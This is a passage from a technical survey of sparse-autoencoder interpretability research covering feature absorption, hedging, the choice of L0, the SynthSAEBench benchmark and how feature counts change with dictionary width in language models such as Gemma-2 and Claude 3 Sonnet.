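With BatchTopK, the new latents can make the shortage worse. A dictionary of 128 latents with an L0 of 25 still has an L0 of 25 after it grows to 192, so the old and new latents have to share an average of 25 activations per input. This could change the old decoder directions for reasons unrelated to missing latents, and the effect would be largest in the narrowest dictionaries.

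Mixing can also persist after its cause is removed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training with an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to the correct value of 11, but many latents were still wrong when training ended. When they began at 20 and lowered L0 to 11, the dictionary recovered the features. They suspect that the mixed latents learned at a low L0 form a local minimum that is hard to leave. If hedging in a narrow dictionary is equally hard to undo, adding latents removes only part of it, and hedging degree underestimates the hedging.

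To look for the best L0 in a language model, where the number of features present is unknown, they use the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{L(L-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left| \cos(d_i, d_j) \right| .$$

When latents mix in the same feature, their directions become more similar. For example, if two otherwise orthogonal latents of length 1 each contain 0.3 of a third feature, their cosine similarity is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. In the artificial data, the average cosine similarity was lowest at the correct L0.

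Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks, probes that used only a few latents also did best at around that L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the researchers estimated the correct L0 to be about 200 to 250. Most of the public dictionaries they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

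These estimates are approximate. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the average similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using this measure to rule out L0 values that are clearly wrong, especially ones that are too low, more than to find an exact optimum. There may not be a single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12, they saw signs that some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed, and they suspect that this L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

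Absorption could also contribute to the sharp rise in similarity at low L0. Two latents that each absorb the same parent, with directions $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 + f_3$, have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Absorption in Gemma-2-2B was worse at low L0, so the rise in similarity and the fall in probe performance could reflect both absorption and the mixing of correlated features. Whether or not absorption contributes, these changes are evidence that the L0 of many public dictionaries is too low.

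The dictionaries in the width experiment had an L0 of 25 or about 50 by default, well below the later estimate for the same layer, so even the widest ones probably contained mixing that hedging degree does not detect.

The best L0 also depends on width, because a wider dictionary has latents for more of the features present on each input. In the artificial data, the best L0 was 7.6 for a dictionary with 25 latents and 11 for one with 50. If L0 stays fixed while width increases, the dictionary gains latents for missing features but falls further below its best L0. Total mixing may therefore decline less with width than hedging degree does, and could in principle increase. Testing this would require raising L0 along with width, but the BatchTopK dictionaries in the width experiment all had an L0 of 25.

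## Counting features when the true number is known

With artificial activations, researchers can check a feature count against the true number, but the result still depends on what qualifies as finding a feature. Absorption and hedging distort the count in different ways in a family of four features, which is small enough to work through by hand.

### A family of four features

Suppose a parent feature is present on 25% of inputs. It has three children, each present on 5% of inputs, and no two children occur together, so the parent occurs alone on 10% of inputs. All four features have strength 1 and directions at right angles to one another. The dictionary has no bias, and its decoder directions have length 1.

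With one latent, squared error is lowest when the latent blends the whole family. The best direction is the leading eigenvector of the second-moment matrix, as in the two-feature case, and it works out at

$$0.94\,p + 0.20\,(c_1 + c_2 + c_3) ,$$

where $p$ is the parent's direction and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the children's. This latent fires whenever the parent is present and at no other time.

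If there are four latents and each child's latent absorbs the parent completely, the parent latent fires only on the 10% of inputs where the parent occurs alone, which is 40% of the parent's occurrences. Each child latent fires exactly when its child is present, but its decoder direction lies halfway between the child's direction and the parent's.

| Dictionary | Latent | Cosine with its feature | Precision | Recall | F1 |
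|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | Parent | 0.94 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Four latents | Parent | 1.00 | 100% | 40% | 0.57 |
| Four latents | Each child | 0.71 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Suppose one analyst counts a feature as found if some latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the feature's direction. This analyst finds only the parent in each dictionary. A second analyst, who requires a firing F1 of at least 0.9, finds the parent in the narrow dictionary and the three children in the wide one. The two analysts have no found features in common in the wide dictionary, even though it has four live latents for four features.

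The widths in between combine both errors. Assume that each child with a latent absorbs the parent completely, and that the parent latent takes the best direction for the inputs left to it. The number of features found out of four is then:

| Criterion | 1 latent | 2 latents | 3 latents | 4 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live latents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cosine of at least 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
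| Cosine of at least 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine of at least 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| F1 of at least 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cosine and F1 both at least 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over the same widths, the average squared error falls from 0.118 to 0.072, 0.029 and then zero. The strictest reasonable test requires a latent to have the right direction and fire on the right inputs. Even as the error improves, the count under this test falls from one to zero when the first child gets a latent. With two latents, though, the parent only narrowly fails the test, with an F1 of 0.89.

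The number of live latents matches the true count of four only because the dictionary width was set to four. The choice of cosine threshold matters just as much. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the widest dictionary's count from one to four, because an absorbing child latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the child feature.

Absorption can therefore leave the number of latents right but make the list of found features wrong. Hedging mixes missing features into a latent that looks adequate. In the one-latent dictionary, three of the four features have no latent, and the only signs of them are three components of 0.20 in the decoder and an activation that rises from 0.94 to 1.14 when a child is present. Neither would worry someone reading the latent's top examples. If the children were common enough, the latent would fail the direction test. At 8% each, for example, its cosine with the parent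 would be 0.87, and the count by direction would drop to zero even though the latent's firing would still be perfect.

### The design of SynthSAEBench

The family is tidier than a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, February 2026) applies the same kind of check to 16,384 known features in a 768-dimensional space. The features overlap, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 between each feature and its closest neighbour.

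To make one activation, the generator goes through these steps:

1. It draws a correlated random number for every feature and switches on those whose number exceeds a threshold, which it sets to give each feature a chosen firing rate. The rates follow a power law from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%.
2. It draws a strength for each active feature, averaging 5.0 for the most common features and 4.0 for the rarest.
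3. It switches off any child whose parent is absent. If several children of one parent are active, it keeps one at random. The strength of a surviving child is scaled up or down with its parent's.
4. It adds up the directions of the remaining features, weighted by strength, plus a constant vector.

About 10,900 of the features belong to 128 family trees. Each tree goes three levels below its root, and a feature in it can have four children. The rest of the features have no hierarchy. The chosen firing rates correct for the children that step 3 removes. Inputs contain 34 features on average.

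Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training dictionaries of only 4,096 latents on these data, because they expect dictionaries for real language models to have fewer latents than there are features, too. A dictionary of that width can have separate latents for at most a quarter of the features. The 4,096 most common features account for about 25 of the 34 present on an average input, so about nine features per input probably have no latent. Each missing feature is rare, but together they can cause a lot of hedging.

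### Three scores and what they leave out

The benchmark's score for directions starts by pairing latents with features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. It then averages over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} |\cos(d_j, w_i)| ,$$

where $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of features, $d_j$ is a decoder direction and $w_i$ is a feature's direction. The initials stand for mean correlation coefficient.

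Uniqueness, a cruder measure, matches each latent to the feature with the highest cosine similarity, and several latents can match the same feature. The score is the number of different features matched divided by the number of latents. Precision, recall and F1 compare each latent's firing with that of its matched feature and are averaged over all latents.

The MCC divides by the smaller of $L$ and $N$, so when there are fewer latents than features, the unmatched features don't lower the score. In the family of four, the one-latent dictionary has an MCC of 0.94 even though it lacks three features, while the absorbing dictionary with four latents has an MCC of 0.78.

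Pairing by direction also makes the F1 score fragile under full absorption. An absorbing child latent is equally close to the parent feature and its child feature, so a small difference in strength determines which one the benchmark pairs it with. In the family of four, the average F1 is 0.89 if the benchmark pairs the child latents with the child features, but 0.39 if it pairs them with the parent, because each child latent fires on only a fifth of the parent's occurrences.

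*SynthSAEBench* publishes scores for five types of autoencoder, among them BatchTopK and the standard sparsity penalty. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold of its own that training adjusts, and a Matryoshka autoencoder must reconstruct the input from nested groups of its first latents as well as from all of them. Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. The table gives averages for two settings of L0:

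| Autoencoder | F1, L0 = 25 | F1, L0 = 20 | MCC, L0 = 25 | MCC, L0 = 20 | Uniqueness, L0 = 25 | Uniqueness, L0 = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Standard penalty | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

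Uniqueness is the closest of the three measures to a feature count, but it is the least informative because it doesn't measure how good the matches are. At an L0 of 25, the standard autoencoder's 4,096 latents match about 3,700 different features. The same number of random directions would match about 3,600, for a uniqueness of roughly 0.88, because every direction has a nearest feature and there are four features for every latent. The random directions would typically have a cosine of only 0.15 with their matches.

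Reconstruction is no better as a guide. Matching pursuit explains 84% of the variance at an L0 of 25, more than any other type, but has the lowest F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, matching pursuit explained more of the variance while its F1 and MCC fell. They attribute this to matching pursuit using accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction.

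### Absorption and the choice of L0

BatchTopK and JumpReLU have a much higher F1 at an L0 of 20 than at 25, although a correct dictionary of this width would have an L0 of about 25. The benchmark's documentation attributes this to absorption. In the family of four, an average of 0.40 features are present on each input, but the absorbing dictionary has an average of only 0.25 active latents, because only one latent fires on each input where the parent occurs, with or without a child. If L0 is set higher than the absorbing dictionary needs, the extra latents have to fire where their features are absent, which lowers precision.

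Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that precision falls and recall rises as L0 increases. That alone doesn't identify absorption as the cause, since a dictionary with noisy firing would show the same pattern, and the benchmark doesn't report an absorption rate. The Matryoshka results do fit the absorption explanation. Matryoshka autoencoders had the least absorption in SAEBench, and here they do best at an L0 of 25. Part of their decline at an L0 of 20, though, comes from the many latents that go dead when L0 is low.

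The activations contain enough information to do much better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on the 4,096 most common features, and the probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with 0.88 for the best dictionary. Every feature here is a direction by construction, so the gap comes from the dictionaries. In a language model, such a gap could also arise because some features aren't directions.

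### Correct firing with the wrong direction

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a later post from the *SynthSAEBench* team, reports a wider gap between the two criteria on the same data. A modified Matryoshka autoencoder reached an F1 of 0.97, matching the probes, but an MCC of only 0.84. An AI system found the modifications by searching for higher scores on this one benchmark, and the post warns that they may be fitted to it. The result still shows that a dictionary can fire almost perfectly on these data while its directions are noticeably wrong.

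A check reported in the comments on that post helps to explain the difference. It replaced the encoder with the true feature strengths and trained only a decoder, again with 4,096 latents. Firing was then perfect by design, but the MCC still reached only about 0.87. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of the measures in SAEBench, reports an MCC of exactly 1 at the same width for a reference dictionary built from the true directions of the first 4,096 features. Training doesn't reach that MCC, presumably because of hedging.

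This is the same effect as in the one-latent dictionary from the family of four, on a larger scale. If the average cosine of 0.87 is typical, a latent's foreign components together are a little over half as long as the component along its own feature. Hedging also damaged firing, but much less than the post's author had expected. That is good news for people who use latents as detectors, but it doesn't help those who use them to steer a model.

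All three measures average over latents, so a dictionary can score well on them while missing most of the features. For example, a dictionary of 4,096 latents could have perfect firing, distinct matches and an MCC near the practical ceiling while 12,288 features had no latent.

The best settings for learning features' directions also differ from the best settings for detecting when they fire, as Shi and colleagues point out in their survey. For BatchTopK, the MCC is slightly higher at an L0 of 25, while the F1 is higher at 20. In another benchmark experiment, when features varied more in strength from input to input, every type of autoencoder learned their directions more accurately but detected their firing less accurately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the occasional strong examples make a feature's direction easier to learn, while the weak ones are hard to distinguish from the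 overlap of other features.

Shi and colleagues also warn about the matching rule. Some studies pair latents and features one to one, while others count a feature as recovered if its cosine with any latent exceeds 0.8, so one latent can match two features. This can't happen if the features are orthogonal, because no latent can have a cosine above 0.71 with two of them. It becomes possible once two features have a cosine of more than about 0.28 with each other.

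All the dictionaries in the benchmark have 4,096 latents, so it provides no evidence on how a count changes with width.

### A preregistered search for merging

An experiment that did vary width produced an outcome that neither absorption nor hedging predicts. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) worked on an open problem from a research agenda by Lionel Levine: determining when an autoencoder recovers a known set of features and when it merges parent features with their children. Plascencia defined each outcome before running the experiment.

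The data have 256 features in 64 dimensions, with random directions and strengths between 1 and 2. Plascencia divided the features into 128 random pairs and made a chosen share of the pairs nested, so that one feature (the child) could occur only when the other (the parent) did. Parents and features outside nested pairs each occur on one input in 32, while children each occur on one in 1,024. The autoencoders used the standard sparsity penalty, and each of ten combinations of settings had 20 runs from different starting points, for a total of 200.

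Recovery required each of the 256 features to have its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. None of the 200 runs achieved this, and together they matched only 215 features out of a possible 51,200. No run contained a merged latent. A feature counted as split if at least two live latents had a cosine of at least 0.95 with it, which happened only in 5 of the 20 runs with 512 latents.

The table gives averages for six of the ten combinations. The last column compares the number of active latents per input with the number of features present.

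| Nested pairs | Penalty coefficient | Latents | Median best cosine | Features with a cosine of at least 0.9 | Active latents (features present) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0.0 | 123 (8) |
| Half | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0.0 | 122 (6) |
| All | 0.01 | 256 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 115 (4) |
| Half | 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 23.1 | 115 (6) |
| Half | 0.001 | 256 | 0.57 | 15.4 | 78 (6) |
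| Half | 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 34.3 | 120 (6) |

The reconstructions were nearly perfect. Plascencia calls this combination of accurate reconstruction, dense firing and poorly aligned latents a diffuse phase. The latents' directions aren't random, because the best of 256 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.35 with a given feature. But few of the latents would count as features under any of the criteria above.

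Plascencia then looked for ordinary explanations. Training for twice as long at the best-aligned setting moved the median cosine from 0.727 to 0.729. Switching to the usual method of training on small random batches raised it only to 0.739, but training ran 64 times faster. This made it practical to try all 165 combinations in the original problem, with 128, 256 and 512 latents and 3,300 runs in total. These runs still showed no recovery and no merging.

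In the original runs with half the pairs nested and a coefficient of 0.001, doubling the width from 256 to 512 latents raised the number of matched features from about 0.3 to about 9 per run. The best combination in the larger set also used 512 latents, twice the number of true features, but matched only 4.6% of the features, or about 12.

### Whether this counts against the toy accounts

The simple accounts predict that a parent and child will produce an absorbing latent if both have latents. With all the pairs nested, Plascencia's data had 128 opportunities for this, and the test found no absorbing latents. This does not clearly contradict the prediction, because the autoencoders failed just as badly to recover the features without nesting. Chanin and colleagues could attribute later errors to the hierarchy because their toy autoencoder had recovered independent features.

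This may be because, in all ten combinations, more latents were active on an average input than the space has dimensions. Some of these activations may be negligible, since any latent above $10^{-8}$ counted as active. Sixty-four suitable directions can represent any vector in 64 dimensions, so a dictionary that can use more than that on every input can reconstruct well without learning the true features. Only the sparsity penalty then favours the true directions, and it evidently did so too weakly or too slowly. The toy experiments avoided this problem because their space had spare dimensions.

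*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar failure in data without any hierarchy. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once, and the dictionaries had the correct width and L0. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost no features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in the version with constant firing rates, so the task was possible. Since BatchTopK failed, limiting the number of active latents isn't always enough to recover the features.

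Both failures may be related to heavy overlap between features. By a rough calculation that assumes random directions, the average cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.37 in both data sets. It is 0.15 in *SynthSAEBench*, where recovery is much better, though still far from perfect. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the value in a language model.

Plascencia's nesting also encouraged absorption only weakly. Absorption reduces the penalty in proportion to how often parent and child occur together. In the toy hierarchy, they do so on 5% of inputs, about 50 times as often as a nested pair does here. Even complete absorption would leave the parent latents with a recall of about 97%.

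The definition of merging is also strict. A merged latent must lie within a distance of 0.05 of a weighted sum of two features, with a weight of at least 0.1 on each and a cosine of no more than 0.9 with either. An absorbing child latent from the family of four would qualify, but not if it also contained 0.1 of a third feature at right angles to the other two. The test for recovery is much looser, since a cosine of 0.95 allows a component at right angles to the feature with a length of about 0.31.

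A hedged latent can count as neither recovered nor merged. The single latent that blends a parent and three children has a cosine of 0.94 with the parent, which is too low for recovery and too high for merging. Plascencia's test could therefore miss both absorption with a little extra mixing and hedging that spreads over many features. A looser definition of merging might have found some merged latents, but the results still wouldn't have shown recovery.

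The study is evidence against assuming that a trained autoencoder reaches the theoretical optimum. For a single parent and child, Levine's agenda proves that the best dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the sum of the two, which agrees with the path-length argument. Plascencia does not claim that training missed such an optimum here. The proof covers two features and a dictionary that finds the best activations for each input, whereas these autoencoders had 256 features and computed the activations with a simple encoder. Comparing the loss of the trained dictionaries with that of the true one would show whether training stopped short or the loss itself favours the diffuse solution.

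A fairer test of absorption would start with settings under which the autoencoder recovers independent features, then introduce nesting. It would also keep the children's frequency the same, as Chanin and colleagues did. In Plascencia's data, nesting a feature makes it 32 times rarer, so rarity, rather than hierarchy, could explain even the slight decline in alignment when most pairs were nested. Plascencia lists a control with matched frequencies as a next step.

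## Counts and coverage across widths in real language models

Researchers who fit dictionaries of several widths to the same activations usually report either coverage, which is the share of a list of concepts that have a latent, or the number of latents in the wider dictionary that have no counterpart in the narrower one. Coverage depends on a rule for deciding that a latent stands for a concept, and the number of unmatched latents depends on a rule for deciding that two latents are the same. Absorption and hedging affect these rules in different ways.

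### Coverage and concept frequency

One of the earliest comparisons is also one of the largest. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They used the standard sparsity penalty. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. The live counts below follow from the dead shares that they report:

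| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The widest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the narrowest, but only about 11 times as many live ones.

Whether a concept has its own latent depends largely on how often it appears in the training text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that wider dictionaries have latents for rarer concepts. In a dictionary with N live latents, a concept that appeared roughly once in N tokens had about an even chance of having its own latent. For the widest dictionary, N was about 12 million.

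The count of live latents is less certain at the largest width. Templeton and colleagues tested for dead latents on 10 million tokens. If its firings are independent, a latent that fires on one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of that size. Some latents counted as dead may therefore represent rare concepts.

Even the widest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs of London, although the model can list them all. *Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the reconstruction can still include information about a borough that has no latent of its own, because several related latents can describe it together. Hedging would have a similar effect, since a latent for London in general could contain a little of each missing borough. The borough result is consistent with hedging but isn't evidence for it, because a combination of clean latents would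 explain it equally well.

### Two biases in a coverage curve

As dictionaries widen, absorption can remove general concepts from a coverage count. In the earlier example of 1,000 S-words, the "starts with S" latent has a recall of 87% in the narrower dictionary, where one word has its own latent, and 61% in the wider one, where ten do. Suppose a concept counts as covered if some latent has an F1 of at least 0.8. With perfect precision, the F1 of the "starts with S" latent falls from 0.93 to 0.76, so the letter is no longer covered, while the number of covered words rises from one to ten. So coverage can rise or fall with width, depending on whether the list of concepts contains words or letters.

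Hedging affects the narrow end of the curve when coverage is judged by a latent's direction. A narrow dictionary may have a latent for a general feature, but with so many other features mixed in that it fails the test. In a wider dictionary, the corresponding latent has a cleaner direction and passes, so coverage rises even though the feature had a latent all along. A comparison that matches latents across widths can also mistakenly count the old latent as lost and its cleaner version as new.

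London boroughs are specific concepts with few children common enough to have their own latents, so absorption can have little effect on them. A list of such concepts mostly shows the gains from width. Templeton and colleagues measured precision by asking Claude 3 Opus to rate whether text that activates a latent fits its description. They had no systematic measure of recall, which is how reliably a latent fires on text that fits its description, because they had no unbiased way to generate such text. As a basic check, they confirmed that a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge fires strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. This is some evidence of recall for that latent, but it doesn't test a general latent with many children.

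The first-letter results on the Gemma-2 models are the most direct evidence that general latents lose recall as dictionaries widen. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test for other general concepts in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. L0 stayed between 35 and 44, so the comparison mostly isolates width. They tried to predict labels, such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a text, from a single latent. Accuracy did not rise consistently with width, and the pattern varied across the eight datasets. The squared reconstruction error, however, fell with each increase in width, from 2.72 to 1.14.

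Absorption would explain why a wider dictionary can have a worse latent for sentiment. Ordinary feature splitting would too, because a latent for positive book reviews misses positive film reviews whether or not a general latent exists. The difference could also be partly chance, since latents vary between training runs and the comparison used one dictionary per width.

In a related test, Leask and colleagues removed up to 50 latents relevant to one class and checked whether this harmed only the recognition of that class. The score tended to fall as width increased on both datasets, though not at every step. A concept spread over hundreds of latents is harder to remove by removing 50 of them, but again the spread could be due to splitting.

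Some parent latents still fire alongside their more specific children. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on embeddings, single vectors that each represent the whole abstract of a scientific paper. Within each dictionary they found "feature families", in which one latent fires on a broad topic and several others fire on parts of it. They identified these families by linking latents that fire together, so the method can only find parents that absorption has left at least partly intact. Their dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents also had different numbers of active latents (16, 32 and 64), so differences between them can't be attributed to width alone.

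### Public dictionaries of several widths

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) includes a series of sparse autoencoders for studying width, with six widths doubling from 16,384 latents to 524,288, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. At a given L0, replacing the original activations with reconstructions from wider autoencoders did less damage to the model's predictions. Most latents also fired less often in the wider autoencoders.

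This drop in firing frequency follows from the growing number of latents, because L0 is the sum of all their firing rates. With an L0 of about 50, the average latent must fire on one token in 330 at the narrowest width and on one in 10,500 at the widest, whatever the latents represent. The drop therefore doesn't show that the latents have become more specific or that absorption has reduced their recall. To find evidence of absorption, one would have to follow a particular latent across widths and find that it fires on fewer of the tokens it should fire on.

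Lieberum and colleagues note that wide dictionaries may use some of their extra latents for common combinations of features they already have. The narrowest dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens and the others in the series on 8 billion, so the first increase in width also comes with more training.

The whole collection has more than 30 million latents across more than 400 dictionaries, and Lieberum and colleagues say that many of them probably overlap. Similar caution applies to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, in which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on many layers of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the smallest of these models, Qwen3-1.7B, they evaluated dictionaries of only about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The millions in the title presumably come from adding up latents over layers and locations, so a feature that persists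 through many layers could be counted many times.

At the same L0, the wider dictionaries for the attention layers preserved the model's predictions less consistently than the narrower ones. He and colleagues suggest that splitting and absorption may be the reason, but they didn't measure either. This explanation seems doubtful, because training favours absorption only when it reduces the loss. A wider dictionary could also match a narrower one by leaving its extra latents unused. A dictionary could reconstruct activations more accurately and still preserve predictions less well, but at layer 2 the wider attention dictionaries also explained relatively little of the variance in the activations. Incomplete training would account for this more simply than absorption.

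### Swapping latents between dictionaries

Coverage tests need a list of concepts. Leask and colleagues avoided needing one by comparing dictionaries with each other. For every latent in a wider dictionary, they found the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in a narrower dictionary. If that similarity was below 0.7, they classified the latent as novel. Otherwise, they treated it as a version, often a finer one, of something the narrower dictionary already had.

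They chose the threshold by adding latents from the wider dictionary to the narrower one, one at a time. Latents with low similarity tended to reduce the squared error because they supplied missing information. Latents with high similarity tended to increase it because they largely duplicated existing latents. To use these high-similarity latents, the researchers had to remove their counterparts from the narrower dictionary, so they swapped whole groups of similar latents at once. These swaps almost always lowered L0.

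Of the 1,536 latents in the wider dictionary, 657 (43%) were novel relative to the 768-latent dictionary. Adding all 657 to the narrower dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, about half of the 18% difference between the two dictionaries. One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the narrower dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When this latent fires, the narrower dictionary's error rises by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the wider one.

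Hedging could inflate the number of novel latents if cleaner versions of old latents fell below the threshold. The addition test partly guards against this, because a cleaner copy of an existing latent would add the same feature a second time and increase the error. Random differences between training runs don't explain much of the 43% either, because 94% of latents had a match above 0.7 when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size. The novel latents are therefore good evidence that narrow dictionaries lack some features altogether.

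The share of novel latents doesn't show how many of the 768 old latents survived. The 879 latents in the wider dictionary that aren't novel could be one match for each old latent plus 111 extras, or many finer versions of a smaller number of old latents. Only a comparison in the opposite direction, from the narrow dictionary to the wide one, would directly test whether hedging makes persistent features look lost.

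Leask and colleagues repeated the procedure on two Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, where a cosine similarity of 0.4 instead of 0.7 separated helpful from harmful additions. Comparing the share of novel latents between models therefore requires comparing the thresholds too.

### When two latents count as the same

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* by Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) distinguishes three kinds of similarity between latents. Decoder similarity is the cosine between their decoder directions. Activation similarity measures whether they fire on the same inputs. If $h_j$ and $h_k$ are the activations of the two latents, it is

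$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{E[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\,E[h_k^2]}} .$$

Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when each latent is removed. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely, even in dictionaries that reconstruct every input perfectly. Two latents can have the same decoder direction but never fire together, or always fire together but have decoder directions at right angles.

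The family of four features from the previous section shows how absorption and hedging produce such disagreements. The table compares the narrow dictionary's only latent, which blends the whole family, with the four latents of the wide dictionary, where each child latent absorbs the parent:

| Latent in the wide dictionary | Decoder similarity | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.94 | 0.56 |
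| Each child | 0.81 | 0.48 |

Three features have gained a latent, so the correct count of new latents is three. With a threshold of 0.7, decoder similarity gives zero and activation similarity gives four. A threshold of 0.9 on decoder similarity would give the correct count in this example, but it would fail if the narrow latent contained more of the children. The children here are also as strong as the parent, so the absorbed direction is a large part of each child latent.

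Adding a child latent to the narrow dictionary wouldn't reveal the mistake. When the child feature is present, the squared error rises from 0.70 to 1.30 because both latents add the parent's direction. By the standard of Leask and colleagues, the child latent would count as a finer version of an old latent, even though it represents a feature that had no latent in the narrow dictionary. Absorption can thus make their method undercount new features. The effect depends on how much of the parent's direction the child latent contains. In Gemma-2-2B, the latent for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the first-letter probe, far too low for the letter alone to make it look like an old latent.

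Absorption lowers activation similarity, but hedging barely changes it. With features of fixed strength, a parent latent's activation similarity to an unabsorbed version of itself is the square root of its recall, which is 0.63 in the family of four. Its decoder similarity to that version is 1. The hedged latent in the narrow dictionary has an activation similarity of 0.996 to a correct parent latent, but a decoder similarity of 0.94. Reporting both measures would therefore help distinguish absorption from hedging.

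Splitting would still be hard to tell from absorption. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if a latent splits into several that write the same direction on different inputs, the original's activation similarity to each new latent is the square root of the new latent's share of the original's squared activation. With an even split into three, each similarity is 0.58, which is below the usual threshold even though the three new latents together reproduce the original's output exactly.

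To avoid a yes-or-no decision, they divide each latent's weight (its average squared activation as a share of the dictionary's total) among the latents of the other dictionary. They choose the division that minimizes the overall mismatch plus a term that spreads the weight a little. In their simplified model of absorption, the share of the general latent's weight that goes to the more specific one equals the share that was absorbed. For the parent and child with frequencies of 25% and 5%, this would be 20%. The result applies when only the latents involved are compared, whereas in a full dictionary the weight could also go to any other latent.

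One pair of latents, from a very small language model trained on children's stories, shows why a graded answer can be useful. Both respond to words such as "mom" and "dad". On stories about families, nearly 99% of the first latent's weight goes to the second, but that makes up only 55% of the second's weight. A count of matches would have to round this partial overlap to zero or one. The experiments compare dictionaries of the same width trained from different random starts, so they don't yet show how absorption or hedging affects matching between widths.

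### Breaking down the latents of a wide dictionary

If many latents in a wide dictionary combine features that already have latents, their decoder directions should be sums of simpler directions. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of their 49,152-latent dictionary. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 latents, with an average of four active on each direction, and explained 55% of the directions' variance.

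The components were often easy to interpret. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The components of the rugby latent included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of a latent's components and asked it to choose the matching latent from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

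Absorption predicts first-letter components like these in the decoder of a child latent. They are more persuasive because the search that found them didn't target first letters. But absorption also requires that a general latent for words starting with E doesn't activate on "Einstein", and the decomposition doesn't test this.

Other components have several possible explanations. The "Germany" component could come from hedging, since mentions of Einstein and Germany are correlated, although hedging should be limited in a dictionary this wide. The language model might also represent Einstein partly as a sum of more general features. In that case, the latent has recovered the model's own direction for Einstein, and the dictionary has no error.

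The components closely resembled latents from a dictionary of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When the researchers replaced the meta-autoencoder's directions with the most similar ones from such a dictionary and retrained its encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. Many latents in the wide dictionary therefore consist partly of directions that a much narrower dictionary would also find. The 49,152 features still can't be reduced to 2,304, because 45% of the variance remains unexplained. Some of that variance may be specific to Einstein or rugby, and an inventory of features would have to include it.

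### Dictionaries from different random seeds

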